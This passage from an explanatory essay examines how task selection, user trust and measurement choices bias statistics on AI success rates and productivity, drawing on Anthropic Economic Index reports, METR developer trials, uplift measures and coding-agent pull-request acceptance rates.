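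They chose ratings for "directional accuracy": a task with a higher rating should generally be harder, or more successful, even if the rating itself is inaccurate. Their chapter on the measures doesn't report how often Claude and the researcher agreed about success. People who leave feedback may also be unusually pleased or annoyed, which would make success easier to judge in their conversations than in ordinary ones.

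In a stricter test of the estimates of human time, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares them with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. Rewording the question made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions.

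But in that test, Claude saw only each task's title and description, so it couldn't be influenced by how the work had gone. For the usage statistics, it reads the whole conversation before estimating how long the task would take a person, so the outcome could influence its estimate. Agreement between two wordings of the question doesn't rule this out either, because the outcome could influence both answers.

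METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because its model judge assessed summaries of whole coding sessions. On 34 sessions with human estimates, the judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too high. The judge also tended to count a session as a success when the user quit without complaining. Because it assessed each session separately, it could count two successes for one repair if an engineer gives up on the payment fault in the evening and starts a new session the next morning.

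METR also told its judge to give failed work a time of zero, because it wanted to count only what people had gained. That is sensible for estimating time savings, but it would make every failed task look trivially easy to anyone who reused the numbers as a measure of difficulty.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), which describes the pilot with three outside groups, acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude traffic. METR, one of the three groups, did find that Claude's time estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers.

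Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the tool's published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, not judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt. The appendix also warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it has little evidence. A yes-or-no question about success can have the same problem, because someone who asks for three restaurant suggestions and leaves may have found one they liked or given up.

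### Three time horizons for similar models

Appel and colleagues plotted success rates against the time a person would need for the task, much as METR does for its benchmark. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. METR's 50% point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2 hours, and most of the November conversations used that model, according to Anthropic (2026).

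| Setting | Task length at 50% success | Who chose the tasks | Help from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | About 2 hours | METR | None |
| API | 3.5 hours | Customers | None within a record |
| Claude.ai | About 19 hours | Users | Follow-up messages |

The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, so it doesn't mean that Claude finished half of a large set of 19-hour jobs. METR's hours also aren't equivalent to Anthropic's, since METR mostly timed people while Anthropic used Claude's estimates.

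The 3.5-hour figure also depends on what counts as one observation. The fitted line uses averages for each O*NET task, so a common kind of request probably counts no more than a rare one. A standard straight-line fit to individual records would pass through their averages, which are 1.7 hours and 49% for the API. If that line sloped downwards, it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours, which is less than half the published figure and slightly below METR's.

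Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for the long horizon on Claude.ai. Users may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, and they may split long jobs into steps and correct Claude along the way. The researchers think selection affects the API too, since its customers choose work that suits automation.

Suppose there are 100 eight-hour jobs, and Claude can do 30 of them without help. If users recognise that Claude can't do 50 of the other 70 and do those by hand, Claude receives 50 jobs and finishes 30, a success rate of 60%. If users instead bring all 100 jobs and their corrections help Claude finish another 30, the success rate is also 60%.

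Anthropic could tell these cases apart by judging each conversation twice, once after Claude's first full attempt and once at the end. Claude would score 60% both times if users had selected the jobs, but 30% and then 60% if they had rescued failures. This wouldn't work when a user gives Claude one piece of the job at a time, because there is no full attempt to judge. For those jobs, researchers would need to give Claude the whole task at once and leave it to work alone.

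Neither explanation is needed if Claude's time ratings depend on whether the task succeeded. Suppose it attempts 100 short tasks and 100 long ones, and succeeds at 70 of the short tasks and 50 of the long ones. If the judge mistakes a fifth of the failed long tasks for short ones, perhaps because so little got done, the success rates become 64% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, which would make the fitted line flatter and the time horizon longer. If the judge instead mistakes a fifth of the failed short tasks for long ones because they looked difficult when Claude struggled, the gap grows to 27 points and the horizon gets shorter.

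So the 19-hour figure can't be read as a measure of Claude's ability, and a later model might not improve on it. Appel and colleagues point out that users may respond to a better model by giving it harder versions of the same O*NET task. The same feedback kept the success rate flat in the threshold model.

### Long-standing users and fixed effects

In the March edition, Anthropic compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations within the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the user's country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

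The comparison within tasks uses *fixed effects*. A simplified version is:

chance of success = baseline for this kind of task + g · L

Here L is 1 for a long-standing user and 0 for a newer one, and g is the gap between them. Each kind of task has its own baseline, so differences between tasks such as legal research and party planning can't affect g. For example, Anthropic compared newer and long-standing users within a cluster of requests for financial analysis and valuation of particular companies, then combined the result with those from the other clusters.

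Suppose newer users succeed at 80% of spreadsheet requests and 60% of legal research requests, and long-standing users do 3 points better at each. If newer users make equal numbers of both, their average is 70%. If spreadsheets account for 60% of long-standing users' requests and legal research for the rest, their average is 75%. Of the 5-point gap, 3 points come from long-standing users' higher success rate at each kind of task, and 2 come from their larger share of spreadsheet requests.

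Anthropic's estimates fell in the same way, so long-standing users seem to have favoured kinds of task at which Claude does well. If harder kinds of work had been hiding their success, the estimates would have risen. The difference is small, though, and the later rise from 3 to 4 points means that the factors covered by the additional controls had been hiding part of these users' lead.

Fixed effects don't remove differences in difficulty within a cluster. A student calculating a company's profit margin and a banker valuing a takeover from incomplete accounts could both appear under financial analysis. Suppose the harder kind of request lowers success by 10 points and makes up 70% of long-standing users' requests but only 30% of newer users'. This difference would lower long-standing users' success rate by 4 points relative to newer users', so an observed lead of 4 points would be 8 on equally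 hard requests. If long-standing users had instead learned which requests to avoid, their lead on equally hard requests would be smaller than the observed one.

In the January edition, Appel and colleagues found that countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates. They suggest that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Across US states, the relationship was positive but became insignificant once they controlled for other factors. Countries differ in many ways besides the difficulty of their requests, so this is weak evidence about individual users.

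People who quit can distort success rates as well as the mix of tasks. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 60% of the time. If half of the less successful group leave within six months, the average success rate rises from 70% to 73.3%, though no one has improved. Controlling for the task would not remove this difference if the two groups differ in skill.

Some of the controls create a different problem because trust or experience can change them. An engineer who learns from experience when to switch from Sonnet to Opus may get better results, but comparing only conversations that use the same model leaves out that benefit. This comparison is appropriate for testing whether experienced users write better prompts for a given model, but not for measuring the whole effect of experience.

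Controlling for the model can also create a false difference. Newcomers who choose Opus in their first week may be unusually technical, while many ordinary users choose it after a year. Comparing newcomers with long-standing users within Opus would then make experience look less useful than it is, because the newcomers would be more technical. If trust leads people to choose Opus, comparing trusting and wary Opus users would have the same flaw.

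Less checking can also hide failures in this data, because Claude judges success from the conversation and may count a wrong valuation as a success if the user accepts it without comment. The 4-point lead could therefore reflect better prompts, different people, easier requests or less checking. It seems plausible that better prompts explain part of the lead, but the March data can't show how much.

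### Novices and experts in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code uses a stricter measure, *verified success*. A session counts only if a model judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching code commit or the user's explicit confirmation. By this measure, 15% of sessions succeeded when Claude rated the user a novice, compared with 28% to 33% when it rated the user intermediate or above.

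These rates already adjust for several differences in the work. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, such as fixing or building software, in the same month, on the same subject, and in the same band of estimated freelance value. It also compared people in software jobs only with each other, and did the same for everyone else. A novice's attempt to repair a shop's checkout would be compared with an expert's attempt at a similarly priced repair. This matches tasks more closely than an O*NET category does, but two repairs with the same price can still differ in difficulty for Claude.

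The main weakness is that Claude rates expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. If two equally experienced engineers guess the cause of the payment fault, one may be right and get a working repair, while the other sends Claude to the wrong file and has to be corrected. Claude could rate the first engineer as more expert because the session went well. Expertise would then seem to predict success, even though success had helped determine the expertise rating.

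Experts may also leave more evidence of success. Another sign of expertise is what the user asks Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is more likely to have a passing test in the transcript. Anthropic raises a similar possibility about managers, who had slightly higher verified success than software engineers in sessions that produced code. Managers may direct an agent well, or they may just be more likely to say when they get what they want.

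Extra evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between novices and experts, because novices also do worse on a looser measure that doesn't require it. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for intermediate users and above. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code being written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

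The value bands could bias the comparison between experts and novices in either direction. If an expert's directions lead Claude to produce more from the same starting request, a judge may price the work higher. The expert's ordinary job would then be compared with a novice's more ambitious one, which would exaggerate the benefit of expertise. But if a failed session leaves little to price, some novices' failures at valuable jobs could fall into a lower band, making novices look better in the high bands and worse in the low ones. Trust can also affect the value, because someone who trusts Claude Code may ask for a whole checkout system instead of one repair.

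Anthropic checked some of its classifier's labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but not the ratings of success or difficulty. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, although two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. It also doesn't know whether people later used or discarded the code.

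### What outsiders can recalculate

Anthropic released data on all its new measures with the January edition, for both Claude.ai and the API. An outsider could use the success rate and share of usage for each O*NET task to calculate how often API requests would succeed if they had Claude.ai's mix of tasks, and vice versa.

The report's figures allow a rough adjustment for the task. Appel and colleagues classified 36% of Claude.ai conversations and 52% of API records as computing and mathematics, and Claude succeeded in 61% of a large cluster of software conversations on Claude.ai. If that rate applied to all computing conversations on Claude.ai, the other conversations would average about 70%. Raising computing's share to 52% would then lower Claude.ai's overall success rate from 67% to about 65.5%, which would explain only 1.5 of the 18 points between Claude.ai and the API. The rest would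 come from more specific differences in tasks, the lack of follow-up messages and the way the API data split sessions.

Reweighting by O*NET task would improve this estimate, but it couldn't separate a one-line correction from a rebuilt checkout if both were classified as fixing software. Separating them would require success rates for each combination of task and difficulty, preferably with difficulty rated from the opening request alone. Checking the March regression would also require the user's sign-up date, the model and the number of messages for each conversation. For the Claude Code study, an outsider would need success counts by expertise within every combination of work type, value band, month, subject and occupation. Many of those groups would be small, so Anthropic's privacy rules could prevent it from releasing the counts.

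Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition, adds monthly data by product and a new classification of what each conversation produces, but its main text doesn't update the success rates or the comparison by time since sign-up. It does separate task mix from behaviour in explaining why autonomy differs between Claude Code and the chat products. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when asking for the same kind of output, and a third from different outputs. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Publishing success rates for each product and kind of output would allow the same calculation for success.

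Even with finer categories, the pilot's data wouldn't show outsiders who quits, because each study drew a separate random sample. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research that follows people over time.

Nobody outside the company can check the underlying conversations either. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, on AI companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI. Researchers can read public conversations and correct a judge's mistakes. But Anthropic notes that public datasets lean towards casual use, so they may contain few of the long, difficult tasks that people give to an AI they trust.

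## How task choice biases studies of AI productivity

Productivity researchers try to measure *uplift*, the change in a person's speed or output caused by having AI. Trust can distort these measurements, much as it distorts success rates, because it influences which tasks enter a study. METR has run two trials with software developers, and the distortion was much worse in the second.

### The first trial

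*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, with 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. If developers had known the results before listing their tasks, they might have picked different work for the two conditions.

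The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β · AI + δ · log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, so β measures the effect of allowing AI. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty. The AI group's average time was 34% higher, partly because it happened to get slightly longer tasks. Adjusting for the forecast lowered the estimated increase to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

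AI made these developers slower. They had forecast that it would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. The result is dated, since most of the developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were superseded long ago.

Task choice affected even the trial by Becker and colleagues. They asked developers to split jobs that would take more than two hours, and one developer described the tasks as "sampled from the small end" of their usual work. Small, well-defined tasks suit experts and may also suit AI, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Some heavy AI users may also have stayed away because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Nobody gave that reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that losing AI would probably keep them from taking part again.

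### Tasks that developers withheld

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time.

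METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. When it surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

To see why the coin toss can't repair this, take a developer with ten tasks that would each need four hours by hand. AI would save a little time on six of them and a lot on the other four, so the developer submits only the six:

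| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six submitted tasks | 24 | 21.6 | 10% |
| Four withheld tasks | 16 | 4 | 75% |
| All ten tasks | 40 | 25.6 | 36% |

Random assignment balances only the tasks that developers submit. With enough developers like this one, the trial would correctly estimate that AI saves 10% on submitted tasks, but it would never detect the 36% saving because the other four tasks are missing from both groups. Recruiting more people who behave the same way would only narrow the interval around 10%. Adjusting for forecast times wouldn't help, since the submitted and withheld tasks take equally long by hand.

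The saving on all the work is:

total saving = (1 − w) · saving on submitted tasks + w · saving on withheld tasks

The trial estimates only the time saved on tasks that developers submit, so the total saving also depends on how much work they withhold. If AI saves 4% on submitted tasks, as it did for the new developers, and would save 75% on withheld ones, the total saving is 11% when a tenth of the work is withheld and 25% when three-tenths is, with work measured by the hours it would take without AI. METR's survey counted the developers who withheld any work, so the share of work withheld can't be calculated from it.

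The estimate is too low only if AI would have saved more time on the withheld tasks. Developers in the first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so developers' expectations about the withheld tasks may also be wrong. However, people can overestimate AI's average benefit and still know which tasks it helps with most. A developer who expects AI to save 18 hours on a task could be far too optimistic and still be right that AI would help more with that task than with others.

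The same problem affects who takes part. More developers than before told METR they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial probably lacks the developers who expect the most from AI. More trust removed tasks from this trial's sample, whereas in the threshold model of delegation it adds harder tasks to an AI system's record.

### Lower pay, unfinished tasks and parallel agents

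METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to risk doing a tedious task by hand. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that developers withheld tasks mainly because they expected more of AI, and that the pay cut contributed. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare. The original 19% slowdown was measured across all 16 developers, but the later 18% saving comes only from the ten who agreed to return at the lower rate. Better AI may explain much of the change, but so could differences between the developers who returned and those who didn't.

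Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can make AI seem to save less time than it does. For example, suppose each group has five tasks that take two hours without AI and five that take ten, and AI halves the time for all of them. If developers finish every task, the average is six hours without AI and three with it, a saving of 50%. If they abandon three of the ten-hour tasks in the group without AI, that group's average drops to 4.3 hours and the apparent saving drops to 30%.

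Adjusting for forecasts would correct this example if the forecasts were accurate, because it would compare tasks of similar length. It wouldn't help with a task that looked short and turned out to be long. In the first trial, developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Developers who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so the unfinished tasks probably had little effect on the result.

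Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long each task took. Suppose two bugs would each take three hours to fix by hand, and an agent needs three hours for each. A developer who runs two agents side by side finishes both in three hours instead of six, but the trial will find no saving if the developer records three hours for each bug. Recording only the minutes spent on each bug could overstate the saving, because it leaves out time lost switching between them.

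Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. If they spend the time AI saves on writing more tests, the trial counts the extra time but not the better code.

### Differences between tasks

If AI's benefit varies a lot from task to task, withholding tasks can bias a study more. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to look for such variation. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea where AI would help, which supports METR's view of the withheld tasks.

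This evidence is thin, though, because TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff after finding that a high cutoff produced a larger gap. The cutoff also favours long tasks over tasks that suit AI. A ten-hour task forecast to take nine hours with AI qualifies, but a 90-minute task forecast to take 40 minutes doesn't.

TFD then made a rough allowance for selection. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, that the missing tasks had a speedup seven percentage points higher, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the largest estimated speedup, 25%. Averaging these figures gave an overall speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately favoured high values and doesn't present the result as a best guess.

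The calculation assumes that half the tasks are missing, which is probably too many, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But it also assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best ones in the sample. If many of them were like the task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, even 20% could be too low.

### Uplift on old tasks, new tasks and value

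Some developers also told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had agents. This is *task substitution*, moving to different tasks because AI has made them take less effort. Even with complete records, the time AI saves would depend on whether we count the work people did before AI or the work they do now.

In May 2026, METR (2026) distinguished three measures. *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster people can do their pre-AI work with AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer their present work would take without it. *Uplift in value* is how many times more valuable their output has become, after any change of tasks. Under certain assumptions:

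uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

For example, a worker might spend six hours a day on task X, which AI speeds up 1.2 times, and two hours on task Y, which it speeds up 10 times. With AI, the same work takes 6/1.2 + 2/10 = 5.2 hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/5.2, or about 1.54.

The worker then starts spending four hours on each task. Without AI, this new day's work would take 4 · 1.2 + 4 · 10 = 44.8 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 44.8/8 = 5.6. AI's abilities are the same in both calculations.

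The value of the worker's output has risen by a factor between 1.54 and 5.6. The lower limit holds because the worker could have used AI to do the old day's work 1.54 times over in eight hours, but chose a different day's work, which must be worth at least as much. The upper limit holds because the worker could have done about 18% of the new day's work in eight hours without AI, but preferred the old day's work. That means the old day's work was worth at least 18% of the new day's, so value can't have risen by more than a factor of 5.6.

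The exact figure depends on how well one task can replace the other. Economists often assume that this substitutability is the same whatever the mix of tasks. On that assumption, the worker's move from six hours on one task and two on the other to four hours on each implies that value rose about 2.6 times.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics of this bias and connects it to price indices, which measure changes in the cost of living. The time a task takes acts as its price, and the working day is the budget. If coffee becomes much cheaper, pricing last year's shopping basket understates the benefit, because it misses the gain to people who switch from tea. Pricing this year's basket at last year's prices exaggerates the benefit, because people wouldn't have bought so much coffee when it was expensive. These two measures are the Laspeyres and Paasche indices,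 and the true change in the cost of living, the Konüs index, lies between them.

### When the inequality fails

The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. More importantly, it assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time in the way that yields the most value. METR acknowledges that people act on the uplift they perceive, which may be wrong, and may spend time on a task to learn skills for the future.

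Misplaced trust can make uplift lower on the tasks a worker chooses after getting AI than on the tasks they did before. Suppose AI doubles a worker's speed at X and does nothing for Y, and the worker used to spend four hours on each. With AI, those old tasks take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. If the worker mistakenly believes that AI helps most with Y and switches to one hour of X and seven of Y, the new eight-hour day's work would have taken nine hours without AI, an uplift of only 1.13.

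The upper limit can also be too high to be of much use. Cunningham and Whitfill use the name *Cadillac tasks* for tasks that people would never have done without AI but now do often because they take so little time. One of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps. Each app now takes minutes instead of months, but the researcher had written almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much.

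A dashboard might take 30 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI. Measuring time saved on the tasks people do with AI gives a saving of 29 hours. But if the user would have spent at most three hours to get the dashboard, the real gain is worth only two hours. Measuring time saved on the tasks people did before AI gives no saving, because the dashboard wasn't one of them. Cunningham and Whitfill show that the first measure can exaggerate the gain from such jobs by any factor.

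Grouping tasks can hide the same problem. METR examines an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks in the O*NET catalogue, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times faster, which gives a gain of roughly 0.11 · ln 5. One might expect this result to be too low because the weights come from work before AI.

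METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from requests people chose to send. Someone might now ask Claude to draft several quick memos but still write the difficult ones themselves. Both kinds of memo fall under the same O*NET task, so the estimate applies the speedup on quick memos to the difficult ones too.

The first trial probably came close to measuring uplift on old tasks, since developers in early 2025 didn't seem to change tasks because of AI. In the second, developers listed tasks knowing that they had an even chance of having to do each one without AI. METR (2026) suggests that the tasks in its trials may therefore lie between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it.

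### Time saved on tasks people chose

METR's study of its staff's transcripts measures uplift on new tasks, and only for the part of the work that people gave to Claude Code. It covers 5,305 transcripts from seven people in January 2026. For each person, METR had a model estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, then divided that estimate by the time the person spent on it. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

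METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the staff's uplift. In a sample of eight code changes made by one person, about three and a half wouldn't have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time needed to do all the work by hand. If that person's time-savings factor were 10 and the extra work had no value, the factor for useful work would be 5.3.

A high factor also applies only to the hours people spend with the agent. Someone who is four times faster during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings has an uplift of 2.5 for the day. METR measured the time spent by counting ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message. If an engineer read an agent's code for half an hour without typing, this method would count none of that time, which would make the factor too high.

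The person with the largest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may produce real uplift that one-task-at-a-time trials miss. It may also lead people to give spare agents less valuable work.

Researchers can ask about value directly in a survey. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. It asked about value in three ways, one of which was how long equally valuable work would take without AI. The median answers were that AI increased value by a factor of 1.4 to 2, compared with a factor of 3 for speed.

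One would expect that gap if respondents were thinking of their new tasks when they answered the question about speed. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. The academic's speed uplift for the whole week is 3.9, even if the website is of little use. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

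People may also misjudge how much value they gain. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. The developers in the first trial believed they had a similar gain at about that time, and they were wrong. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

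### Estimates from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa of METR, in a note from July 2026, tried to infer uplift from how much code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest model:

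uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of time once spent on coding. The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers must have become about 23 times faster at coding and moved much of their time to other work, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, they must have become 4.2 times faster and spent nearly all their time on code, which gives an uplift of 3.07. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, after allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

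The model treats the choice to write more code as evidence that the code is valuable. If researchers write it because they overrate AI or enjoy using it, the estimate will be too high. In the simplest version of the model, uplift drops below 2 if less than half the present output is equivalent to the old code. In the first METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Adjusting for that much padding lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software releases.

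The research group Epoch AI estimated how long code would have taken to write by hand, instead of counting lines. It had three language models estimate the time for each accepted change by 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. The share of contributor-days with more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% figure is based on only 101 days. The share was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, based on 422 days, so the later increase was steeper than the rise from 2% to 8%.

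If the estimate and the date are right, a day with over 24 hours' worth of work can't be ordinary unassisted work. But both are uncertain. For the median change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI inferred working days from when contributors saved their code, so if someone worked for three days and saved everything on the last, all the hours would count towards that day.

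Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. As Codex improves, its developers may add features they would once have skipped. The share of very productive days would then rise even if those features added little value.

### Newer results from METR

Researchers can also avoid relying on people's choice of tasks by measuring what a company achieves. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week METR assessment that found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

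An unneeded dashboard wouldn't raise this measure, because it wouldn't improve the next model. But the measure depends on which benchmarks METR used, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

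In early December 2026, METR's Chinese-language research list, *研究*, still showed no successor to the second developer trial. In a smaller METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants did not choose their task. They all had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

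Nobody could withhold this task or replace it with one that suited AI better. But the figure compares two AI systems rather than work with and without AI, and it covers only one task, which METR chose. In their own jobs, people might gain more from the newer model by giving it work they wouldn't have trusted Opus 4.6 to do, or less if little of their work resembles speeding up a script.

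## Adjusting comparisons between systems that receive different tasks

Doctors choose treatments for their patients much as the software team chooses agents for its bugs, and a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments has become the standard example of how this can mislead. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a newer keyhole procedure for 83%. Yet open surgery did better on small stones and also on large ones:

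| | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to clear by either method. They made up 75% of the open-surgery cases and only 23% of the keyhole cases, which was enough to give open surgery a lower overall success rate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

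### Standardising to the same mix

*Standardisation* recalculates each success rate as if both treatments had received the same mix of cases. The first step is to choose the mix. Of all 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The second step is to weight each treatment's success rates by those shares:

open surgery: 0.51 · 93.1% + 0.49 · 73.0% = 83.3%

keyhole procedure: 0.51 · 86.7% + 0.49 · 68.8% = 77.9%

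*Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same weights and also ranks open surgery first. The 5.4-percentage-point lead is less certain than textbooks tend to imply, because with so few patients the margin of error is between six and seven points either way. Standardising by stone size also doesn't adjust for other differences between the patients, such as age.

Stone size is suitable to adjust for because it was fixed before anyone chose a treatment. Adjusting for the length of the patient's hospital stay would be a mistake, since the stay depends partly on the treatment. With a coding agent, the equivalent mistake would be to adjust for how many corrections its code needed.

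### Acceptance rates of coding agents

Public records of coding agents allow the same calculation. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to popular projects, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. The agents have changed a great deal since then, but they are still hard to compare for the same reasons.

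Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, counted this subset by agent and by type of task, such as adding a feature, fixing a bug or editing documentation. Standardising their acceptance rates to the mix of types across all five agents hardly changes them:

| Agent | Share that were features or bug fixes | Acceptance rate | Standardised rate |
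|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66% | 83% | 83% |
| Cursor | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 59% | 59% |
| Devin | 65% | 54% | 53% |
| Copilot | 74% | 43% | 43% |

Task type explains almost none of the 40-point gap between Codex and Copilot, because the agents receive similar mixes of tasks and Codex leads on every type.

The choice of mix can matter more when an agent has few cases of some types. Rahman and colleagues also report averages that weight every type equally, and these put Claude Code (66%) almost level with Cursor (67%). With the actual mix of work, Cursor leads by about five points. Equal weighting gives Claude Code's five changes to automated build-and-test systems as much influence on its average as its 250 new features.

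Like Anthropic's task categories, these types say little about difficulty, so developers may still have given Copilot the harder features and the harder bugs.

### Which pull requests to count

The gap between Codex and Copilot depends far more on which pull requests researchers count. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) excludes pull requests that were still open, which made up more than a fifth of Copilot's and about 4% of Codex's. A blog post with almost the same title, *Why Agentic PRs Get Rejected* (2026), gives the resulting rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* counts only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licences, and only if someone other than the creator reviewed or commented on them.

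| Pull requests counted | Codex | Copilot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 43% | 40 points |
| Closed | 86% | 55% | 31 points |
| Closed, with outside feedback and a permissive licence | 78% | 68% | 10 points |

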